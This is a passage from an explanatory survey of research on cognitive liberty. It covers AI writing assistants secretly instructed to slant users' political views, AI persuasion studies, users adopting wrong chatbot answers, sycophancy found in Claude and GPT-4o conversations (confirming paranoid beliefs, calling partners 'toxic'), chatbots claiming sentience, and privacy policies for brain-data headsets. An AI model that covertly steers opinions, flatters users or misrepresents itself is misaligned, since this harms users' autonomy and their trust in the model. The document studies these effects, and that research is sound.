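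If the finding holds for office work, it changes the choice that Mira and Omar face. Their pill was worth taking because it helped one of them beat the other. If a pill only made them work longer, both would lose sleep, and neither would be more likely to get the promotion unless their employer rewarded visible effort.

Christman's division of autonomy into competence and authenticity helps describe what happened to the volunteers. They became less competent at reaching the goal they had accepted, but they pursued it with more energy, so nothing suggests that the drugs changed what they cared about. People may not notice this kind of loss. In 2013 Ilieva, Boland and Farah found that healthy people who took amphetamine thought it had improved their performance, although tests showed little or no improvement. Someone could therefore check whether a stimulant helps her by comparing her work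 with and without it, preferably without knowing on which days she took the drug.

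## Experiments with AI writing and conversation tools

Text on a screen can push someone's opinion on a political question in a chosen direction within minutes, often without the reader noticing, whereas researchers have little reliable evidence that a drug or an electric current can do so. Sofia was exposed to such text when a company secretly tuned her writing assistant to favour one party. Researchers have built assistants much like hers and tested them on volunteers who did not know about the slant.

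### Finishing someone else's sentence

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestion word by word or keep typing. The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. They repeated this instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to follow the writer's own view.

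Each assistant roughly doubled the odds that people would argue its side. Participants then answered a questionnaire about their own views. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the average effect of brain stimulation on moral judgement.

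Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions supported their own view, and only 30% did when the suggestions opposed it. The researchers had not asked for opinions before the task, because they feared that people would then stick to their first answer. They could therefore compare groups, but could not show that any particular person had changed their mind.

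Two later preregistered experiments, with 2,582 people in total, dealt with this problem. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in *Science Advances* in March. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote alone, some received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without help.

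People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole change. The assistant also made suggestions repeatedly and continued the writer's own sentences, but the experiment does not show which of these features mattered.

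About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their attitudes also moved towards the AI's position. This group was self-selected, not random. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started further than average from the AI's position, which makes their shift more striking.

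In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote. Their topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while those who wrote alone did not.

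Roughly three quarters of the people who received AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers expected a warning to help, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. They told some participants about the bias before the writing task and others immediately afterwards. Dolan reports that neither message reduced the shift.

### From a suggestion to an opinion

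The leading explanation is that people come to believe what they have written, but psychologists disagree about why. Suppose a woman with no firm view on fracking accepts a suggested sentence about how it pollutes drinking water. She may feel uncomfortable disagreeing with her own essay and adjust her opinion to match it. Or, when asked her opinion, she may look back at what she wrote and conclude that she must be against fracking. A third possibility is that arguments against fracking come to mind first. This explanation also fits the people who accepted no suggestions, since they still read them. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to decide between these explanations.

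In the 2023 experiment, the slant appeared in participants' first sentences and remained about equally strong to the end. This suggests that good arguments did not gradually persuade them, since the slant should then have grown as they wrote. However, the evidence comes from their essays, and their beliefs may have changed differently.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people form ideas while writing with AI. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking. The writers had begun by searching their memories, but a suggestion arrived whenever they paused to think. One said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

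When the assistant made a suggestion, the writers considered whether they agreed with it, which is much easier than working out their own view. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". After accepting a sentence, people often reworded it or added an example from their own lives, which made the assistant's idea sound like theirs. Even someone who disliked the suggestions might spend the next few lines arguing against them, so the assistant still influenced what the essay was about.

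Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of mentioning it, and 1.65 times the odds of mentioning it in text they typed themselves. Part of this link may run the other way, because a model continues what the writer has started and will suggest text about bullying to someone already writing about it. But the writers' own interests can't explain why people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, because the researchers had assigned the assistants at random.

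Most of the writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered. This may help explain why warnings failed. A writer who knows an assistant is biased can look for false or extreme sentences and find none, because each suggestion is reasonable and the bias lies in what the assistant leaves out.

Mor Naaman, who worked on all of these studies, told Science News that he now uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This habit is consistent with the interviews, though the experiments did not test it. It would not add much time either. In the 2023 sessions, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% faster, probably because they spent so long reading suggestions.

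### Help that nobody meant to slant

All of these assistants had hidden instructions to take a side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary models without such instructions. They asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals. Each person wrote a paragraph on each proposal, then received one that Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote from the person's rating, notes or paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

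People edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About 10,000 readers then judged the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. With AI help, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. Yet when the researchers warned a new group that the AI tended to do this, people edited no more often and liked its text just as much.

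In about half of the cases where writers preferred the AI's version, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own words. Some may have been right, since a person who finds writing difficult can hold a stronger view than her paragraph conveys. The study measured readers' impressions and did not test whether the writers' opinions changed. But if people come to believe what they have written, someone who presents a very confident paragraph as her own might become more confident herself.

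A short instruction to the model to preserve the writer's position did not reduce the distortion. Training other software to select less distorting drafts did reduce it, but users liked the text less. A company that wants satisfied customers may therefore have little reason to correct the problem, even if it never intended to influence anyone.

### Arguing openly

A chatbot that argues with its user makes its attempt to change her mind more obvious, but it can still be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British adults rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model arguing for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000.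 The table gives the average shift in ratings relative to people who chatted about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Shift towards the policy, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Ordinary people who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

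AI was almost three times as persuasive as an ordinary person, but about one and a half times as persuasive as an elite debater. Its advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When its speed and length were limited, it tied with the coached debaters. These results are for text, and a debater might do better face to face.

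The effects extend beyond questionnaire answers to behaviour. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to give real money to a children's charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

Many philosophers think people should change their minds for good reasons, and an open argument can provide them. But an AI can produce 300 words of factual claims faster than anyone can check them. Someone overwhelmed by claims may give in without assessing them, even though every claim was made openly.

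### Why one warning worked

Warnings did not reduce the influence of slanted autocomplete, but they did make open arguments less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which was told to change their mind while staying truthful. Without a warning, their agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

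Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. In this group, agreement fell by only 0.86 points, so the warning reduced the effect by 28%. These participants also wrote more and argued back more.

The difference may lie in how each tool influences the user. In a conversation, the AI's claims are separate from the user's own, so a suspicious user can dispute them. Autocomplete offers words in the user's own voice while she is mid-sentence, so to resist it she would have to notice that a thought she was about to express had come from the suggestion.

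The content of the warning may matter just as much. Learning that a tool is biased against her party gives someone a reason to resist it, whereas if she learns only that it is biased, she may not know what to do about it. The experiment supports this explanation, because both partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than a message saying only that AI models can be biased and that their makers try to correct this. The best way to separate the two explanations would be to give a partisan warning to people using slanted autocomplete, which neither team did.

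People can also resist persuasion without gaining control over their own thinking. ChatGPT's arguments supported the economists' consensus, so people who read the partisan warning were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. If they rejected a good argument because of who they thought was behind it, their thinking had become less responsive to reasons. A rival party or company could use such warnings to stop people from listening to accurate information.

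### Eight weeks of passing remarks

An open conversation persuades only the people who take part in it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested political persuasion hidden in an everyday assistant. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks. They then secretly changed it for some users so that, for eight weeks, it argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was an opening in a conversation about work or money. Other users kept the ordinary version, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

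The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from no effect, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested economic topics, 40% of users with the altered chatbot never saw it mentioned. On average, users had only two or three conversations that mentioned it. This is reassuring about chatbots that slip in an occasional remark, but less informative about tools that influence people on subjects they raise themselves.

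A smaller test in the same project is closer to Sofia's case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly favourable towards it with some of them and balanced with the rest. The favourable version improved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So once people are discussing a subject, a hidden slant can still affect their attitudes weeks later. Writing assistants easily get people to engage with a subject, because their users have already decided what to write about.

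The slanted autocomplete tested by Williams-Ceci and colleagues shifted participants' views almost as much as the open conversation about basic income, which moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The comparison is rough because the topics and participants differed, but unnoticed suggestions may sometimes influence people as much as an open argument does. The autocomplete experiments did not include a human co-writer for comparison.

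### Taking an answer without checking it

People can also let AI reason for them when nobody is trying to persuade them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately delegating a task, as someone does with a calculator. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people overall, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

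Most participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. On randomly chosen puzzles, the researchers made it give the tempting wrong answer with a confident explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. They were more confident than those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

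When people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. This figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because the wrong answers were ones that people often think of for themselves, and those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some people may have checked the chatbot's answer and accepted it because it matched their own intuition. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

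In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. People can therefore check more carefully when they have a reason to, but these participants still accepted more than half of the errors.

If Sofia finds out that she got a puzzle wrong, she can learn to trust the chatbot less next time. She can't get that kind of feedback on her view of the death penalty, because it depends partly on her values. She may guard her political opinions more carefully than her puzzle answers, but these experiments did not test that.

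### Would people keep the opinion if they knew?

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes, and people often have no settled view on many of the topics. Someone can change her mind about standardised tests because she has learned something about them, and still want the same things for children. That is a much smaller change than Ana's loss of ambition. The death penalty is closer to people's basic values, and Scientific American reports that the shift appeared across the topics. But even on that topic, one essay cannot show whether the writer's values changed.

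Under Christman's later test, an attitude is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it on learning how she acquired it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues came close to running this test when they told some participants about the assistant's bias just after they had finished writing. These participants' attitudes stayed where the assistant had moved them. Perhaps they reconsidered their new opinions and found them sound, in which case the opinions pass the test.

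However, most people who saw the biased suggestions denied that the assistant had influenced them. A person who believes this may have learned something about the tool, but she sees no influence on her own opinion that she could disown. To apply Christman's test properly, researchers would have to show her the answer she gave weeks earlier beside her new one, explain what happened in between, and ask which she wanted to keep.

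## What studies of products in use have found

In everyday use, people ask AI assistants about their marriages, their health, and whether a colleague is plotting against them, while volunteers in experiments write about assigned topics such as fracking. Studies of everyday use show what people do with a product, but the researchers have not recorded users' opinions beforehand or given a similar group a different product for comparison.

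*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of whether everyday use of an AI assistant weakens people's control over what they think and do. The researchers analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer site for Anthropic's assistant Claude.

### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, although she has always cared more about nature. Or she might be short of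 time and send a public comment drafted by the assistant that does not express her real position. In Christman's terms, the false belief damages her competence, and the other two cases raise doubts about authenticity.

A transcript rarely reveals what a user values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

- **Distorted beliefs:** the assistant confirms doubtful claims or presents guesses as facts.
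- **Delegated value judgements:** the user lets the assistant decide what is right, or who is a good person.
- **Delegated actions:** the user hands over decisions or messages that matter to her values.

Each conversation was rated none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. For example, the potential for delegated action is mild when someone asks "should I send this now?" and severe when they hand over decisions in many areas of life.

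One Claude model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as requests for help with code, which left about 110,000. A more capable Claude model rated these and looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. To protect privacy, software then grouped and summarised the conversations, so the phrases quoted below are a model's illustrations and may not be users' exact words.

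The table combines the paper's figures with those in a summary by Anthropic.

| | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Delegated value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Delegated actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

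These rates are low partly because about 40% of the conversations with Claude involved software development, which almost never raised concern. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate that, at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. This is a count of conversations, not of people harmed, and one person in a crisis might account for several. The estimate also applies Claude's rate to a much busier chatbot, whose users and answers may be different.

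In the worst conversations about beliefs, users suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Claude seldom invented facts. More often it agreed with the user's suspicion, and the user came back with a larger one. In conversations about values, people asked "am I wrong?" and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. In conversations about actions, it wrote romantic messages with emojis and advised users how many hours to wait before sending them.

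Some users who had sent such messages regretted it at once, saying "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". This resembles the estrangement that some DBS patients describe, although it concerns a single message rather than a person's character. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and still believed them.

### Why users approved

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations with this feedback. Conversations rated as having moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average on all three measures.

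The most likely reason for the high ratings is that people give feedback before they know the consequences. A man who asks whether his girlfriend is manipulating him may feel understood when the assistant says yes. If the answer was wrong, he will find out later or not at all. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. It stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs, since people who are sure the assistant helped them see the truth have no reason to complain. Some people may also like having someone else decide. The data cannot separate these explanations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

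Companies use people's approval to train assistants. They often build a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the assistant to produce answers the model scores highly. If people prefer an assistant that takes over their judgement, training could make it do so more often.

Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations in which a user invited Claude to take over. Claude wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model chose the best. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed how often it chose one that took over the user's judgement. So the preference model did not noticeably favour such answers, as users seem to, but it did not select against them either.

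Training on users' approval probably made one version of ChatGPT worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers felt that the new version was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial liked it. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Because the company had made several changes at once, it could conclude only that the ratings had probably amplified the problem.

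Companies can also train models to avoid this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users argued with it. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems and tested them on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, asking the new models to continue each one. In the relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from this training, because much else had changed between the two models. Given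 the improvement, the rates from December 2025 may not describe newer models.

### What one conversation can show

Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next. Someone who sends a message Claude wrote and loses a friend over it may never come back to say so. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

But false alarms could also make the figures too high. The model flagged about 270 conversations, a rate of 0.018%, from roughly 13,000 with moderate or severe potential for delegated action. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred of those 13,000, about half of the 270 would be mistakes. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed cases to check it against.

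The failure to detect any harm to values is even less informative. The researchers had no confirmed example to test their method on, and they looked for signs such as regret. A person whose values had changed might regret nothing, like the selfish father who woke up with new values and embraced them, so the method would probably have missed his case too.

The ratings of potential harm are also uncertain. The model could not check, for example, whether a user's girlfriend really was manipulative, so some of the beliefs it counted as possible distortions may have been true. To test the model, one person rated 50 conversations by hand. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on a four-level scale, a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every correct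 answer except "severe".

Anthropic was also studying its own product. Two of the four authors worked there, and its models screened, rated and summarised the conversations. Other researchers can apply the published rating instructions to other chatbots, but they cannot check the original transcripts. The company did publish unflattering results, including a rise in potential harm among conversations with user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may partly reflect a change in who gives feedback.

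Independent researchers have found similar exchanges by studying people who say a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 such people. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in about a fifth the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports, mostly about ChatGPT, that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those.

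Moore and colleagues could follow people across many conversations, which Sharma and colleagues could not. But everyone in these two studies came forward, or had a relative or friend come forward, because something had gone wrong. The studies therefore cannot show how common such harm is, or whether a chatbot started a delusion rather than agreeing with one already developing.

### Is asking for advice a free choice?

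Users in Anthropic's study asked "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answer, "voluntarily ceding" their judgement. Anthropic stresses that they were not passive victims. One could argue that nobody interfered with their cognitive liberty, because a right to control one's own mind should include the freedom to take advice, even bad advice. Sharma and colleagues partly agree, noting that some adults willingly let others take charge and that treating a doctor as an authority is usually appropriate.

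However, asking for advice does not mean consenting to any flaws it may have. The man who asks about his girlfriend wants an outsider's opinion. If the assistant agrees with almost anyone who asks, he hears his own suspicion repeated and mistakes it for a second opinion. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) likewise argues that when people delegate tasks to an AI, keeping the final choice over whether to use its output "does not by itself establish control" over the resulting action. The people who wrote with slanted autocomplete could also reject every suggestion, and their opinions still shifted.

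People also regret messages they wrote freely and without help, so regret is weaker evidence of lost control than it seems. The users' circumstances are better evidence. Sharma and colleagues found more signs of actual harm among people who treated Claude as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it or were in distress. Someone who has to ask whether to shower or eat first is more dependent than someone who wants a second opinion on a job offer.

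An assistant can advise both people and still respect their freedom. It can ask what they think first, and say when it has heard only one side. Sharma and colleagues classify a conversation as having no potential for delegated value judgements when the assistant helps a user clarify her own values.

### What headset companies say about brain recordings

Headsets that record brain activity have also reached consumers. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Promise and peril*, the number of companies selling neurotechnology to consumers grew from 41 in 2014 to 153 in 2024.

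The most detailed study of what these companies may do with recordings is the Neurorights Foundation's *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024). It reviewed the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies whose devices record neural activity and are available without a doctor's involvement. Two researchers assessed each document separately, and a third helped settle disagreements.

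| What the policies say | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Mention neural data explicitly | 13 |
| Allow the company to share personal information in some circumstances | 20 |
| Rule out sharing | 1 |
| State that the company does not sell data | 4 |
| Give customers a right to have data deleted | 14 |
| Mention encryption | 6 |

The review's best-known finding is that 29 of the 30 companies can pass data to others. That number includes nine whose policies are unclear, so only 20 companies say they may share personal information, and it is not always clear that "personal information" includes brain recordings. Eight companies had no published policy covering their devices. They had either a policy for their website only or no policy.

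A policy also does not show what a company does. A firm that never mentions encryption may still encrypt its data, and one that promises to delete recordings may not do so. The review does show that most customers could not have learned from these policies what would happen to their brain recordings, so their consent was poorly informed, whatever the companies did later.

Since then, several American states have passed laws on neural data, but the privacy policies may not have become much clearer. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026) describes a new study of devices sold without a prescription. The study found that the policies were still ambiguous, recordings crossed borders, and companies reserved the right to use the recordings for other purposes. The foundation did not repeat the 2024 count, so its findings cannot show how many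 of the 30 companies have improved.

### Workers, pupils and suspects

The review left out devices that companies sell to other businesses, so it provides little evidence about monitoring by employers. The best-known examples come from newspapers. In 2018 the South China Morning Post reported that production workers at Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric, a Chinese manufacturer, wore caps with sensors that monitored their brainwaves, and that managers used the data to adjust the pace of work and the length of breaks. An official at a state power company told the newspaper that similar monitoring had raised its profits by about 2 billion yuan in four years. That is the company's own estimate, and profits may have risen for other reasons.

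Mindwise's *Brain Data Leak Out* warns that an employer who relies on unclear signals might discipline a worker for a state of mind she was never in. She would have no easy way to prove the employer wrong.

In 2019 pupils at a primary school in eastern China wore headbands that were supposed to show how well they were paying attention. The headbands came from BrainCo, one of the companies in the 2024 review. The Guardian reported that the school stopped using them after an angry public reaction. The pupils had less choice than an adult who buys a headset, because the decision was up to their school and parents.

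Police have used brain recordings as evidence. In 2008 The New York Times reported that an Indian judge had convicted a woman of murdering her former fiancé and had cited a brain-wave test as evidence that she remembered the crime. Two years later, India's Supreme Court ruled against compulsory testing. If the software behind such a test is wrong, an innocent person may go to prison because of a signal they cannot control or explain.

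These cases prove that employers, schools and police have used brain sensors, but not how many still do.

### How recording could lead to influence

The devices in these cases recorded brain activity without altering it, but other people can use such recordings to change what someone does. For example, a worker who knows her manager can see her attention score may stop letting her mind wander.

A device can also respond to the brain activity it records. The Muse headband, according to its maker, detects when a meditating user's mind wanders and guides her back. She chose that influence and can take the headband off. The risk is that somebody else will use the same method for a purpose she did not choose. Mahieu (2025), in *Why EU Policy Must Catch Up to the Neurotechnology Boom*, imagines headphones that sense when a worker is tired and suggest a break. The worker looks at social media, sees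 an advertisement at her weakest moment and buys something on impulse.

For an advertiser to do this deliberately, the headphones would have to detect tiredness reliably, their maker would have to share the signal within minutes, and the advertisement would have to work better on tired people. Mahieu presents this as theoretically possible, not as something that has happened. Genser and colleagues cite scientists who have examined consumer headsets and find that many of the companies' claims lack support, which is reason to doubt that the headphones could detect tiredness reliably. Better software could change this, and might also find signs of a brain disease in a recording made to measure attention.

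An AI assistant can often learn about a user's state of mind without a sensor, because the user describes it. In about 1 in 330 of the Claude conversations, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. An advertiser looking for people at a weak moment would learn far more from what they typed to an assistant than from a brain-sensing headband.

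## What surveys show about willingness and pressure to enhance

Survey respondents say what they would change about their minds and whether they expect others to pressure them to do so. Surveys reach far more people than interviews with implanted patients do, but most of the answers are predictions, because few of those who say they would refuse a brain chip, or feel pressure to get one, have ever had to decide.

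### Traits people would rather leave alone

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of young, healthy people's willingness to take drugs that would improve their social, emotional or mental abilities. The researchers also had people rate how fundamental various traits are to personal identity. In the ranking of 19 traits given in Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness came lowest, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness highest. Ana's implant increased her self-control, which ranked exactly in the middle, but reduced her motivation, which ranked fifth from the top.

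People were much more reluctant to enhance a fundamental trait, such as feeling comfortable in company, than a less fundamental one, such as concentration. The worry they mentioned most was authenticity. But when an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, interest rose and the preference for enhancing less fundamental traits disappeared. Perhaps the slogan manipulated people, or perhaps it reminded them that a drug might help them become more themselves, as many OCD patients said of DBS. Either way, if a slogan can change which traits people are willing to enhance, their reluctance is weak evidence that those traits are essential to a person. People may also refuse a kindness pill because they think they are already kind enough.

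Refusing a drug is also different from wanting to ban it. Riis and colleagues found that people's moral views of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. According to Mind Hacks, views on bans depended more on fairness and competition than on identity.

Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018), in *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, tried to extend the finding to an imaginary brain stimulator with no side effects. They used the eight most and eight least fundamental abilities from the earlier list. About half of their 894 online participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use the device on themselves, and the rest rated how likely they would be to use it on others. Both groups considered healthy people as well as people with brain injuries.

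Overall, people's willingness to alter a trait did not depend on how fundamental it was, which Medaglia and colleagues report as a departure from the earlier result. However, the average combines two opposite tendencies. In their statistical model, people deciding about others were 0.18 points more willing to alter fundamental traits than peripheral ones, while people deciding about themselves were about 0.17 points less willing. Riis and colleagues had asked people only about themselves, so the second figure is the fairer comparison, and it supports their finding. The difference is small, though, and mixes enhancement with repair.

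People would sooner adjust someone else's empathy than their own. This may seem alarming, but participants were most willing to use the device on others when it repaired an injury, and the questions did not say whether the other person had agreed. People seem more cautious when a change is compulsory. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* describes an American study in which 293 people read about a 13-year-old bully who could enter a programme to increase empathy, using either a pill or a video game. They were significantly less supportive of a mandatory drug. The American public seemed open to pursuing the same moral improvement by other means, so many people apparently care about how an influence acts on the mind as well as its effect.

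### What Americans said about brain chips

The most widely quoted national figures come from Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in March 2022. Pew surveyed 10,260 American adults in the first week of November 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*. Pew asked about chip implants that would let healthy people process information faster and more accurately. Of the respondents, 56% thought widespread use of these chips would be bad for society, 13% thought it would be good, and 31% were not sure. Most would not want one themselves (78%, compared with 20% who would).

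Six in ten thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip if the chips became widespread, while 38% thought most would not. The question was about other people, so the answers do not show whether respondents expected to feel pressure themselves or give in to it. They also do not show where respondents thought the pressure would come from. Someone could have given the same answer while thinking of an employer who threatens to dismiss workers without chips, which may be coercion, or of a neighbour who gets promoted after buying one, which is not.

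Many respondents also doubted that the chips would leave their users in control. About half (51%) expected unwanted changes to the brain to happen "a lot", and another 41% expected them some of the time. More respondents thought widespread use would make people's judgement and decisions worse (31%) than thought it would improve them (24%). Pew also found that 65% wanted the people who get the chips to play a major role in setting standards for their use, compared with 46% for the manufacturers and 44% for federal agencies.

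In the survey, 59% of respondents said an off switch would make widespread use more acceptable. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, reported this as six in ten Americans being willing to consider having a chip if they could switch it on and off. The survey question didn't ask that, and a person can think a switch makes a product more acceptable and still not want it.

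Opinion in 2021 had not changed much since 2016, when two-thirds of Americans told Pew Research Center they would not want a chip to improve their concentration, though the questions were worded somewhat differently. When Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024, Pew's *Computer chips in human brains* still relied on the 2021 answers, so it describes what Americans thought before most of them had heard of anyone with such a device.

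### Consent, personality and being left behind

A newer British survey asked more directly about consent. *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri et al., 2025) reports a survey of 806 adults conducted between December 2023 and March 2024. Of these, 46% worried that someone might implant a BCI without proper consent, and 32% did not. Asked what would stop them from getting an implant, about 31% chose the fear that it might alter their personality, far fewer than chose the risks of surgery (74%) or the cost (67%). Most participants came from an online panel and two-thirds had a degree, so these figures may not hold for Britain as a whole.

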